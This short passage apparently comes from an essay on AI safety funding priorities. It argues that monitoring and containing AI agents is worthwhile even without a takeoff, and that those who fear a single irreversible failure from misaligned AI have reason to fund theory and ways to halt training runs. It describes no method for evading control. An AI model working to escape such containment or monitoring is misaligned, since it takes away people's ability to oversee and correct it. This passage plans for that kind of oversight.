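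Work on containing and monitoring agents is useful even to someone who expects no takeoff, because companies already let AI run code and handle private data. It would also make automated alignment research safer. Some social defences are also useful without a takeoff. Chan and colleagues recommend better medical countermeasures and emergency plans, which could save lives in a natural pandemic or an attack unrelated to misaligned AI.

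People who expect serious failures to be gradual can reasonably spend most of the remaining money on experiments with current models. People who see a substantial chance of a single irreversible failure have reason to fund theory as well, along with ways to stop a training run or verify that others have stopped theirs.
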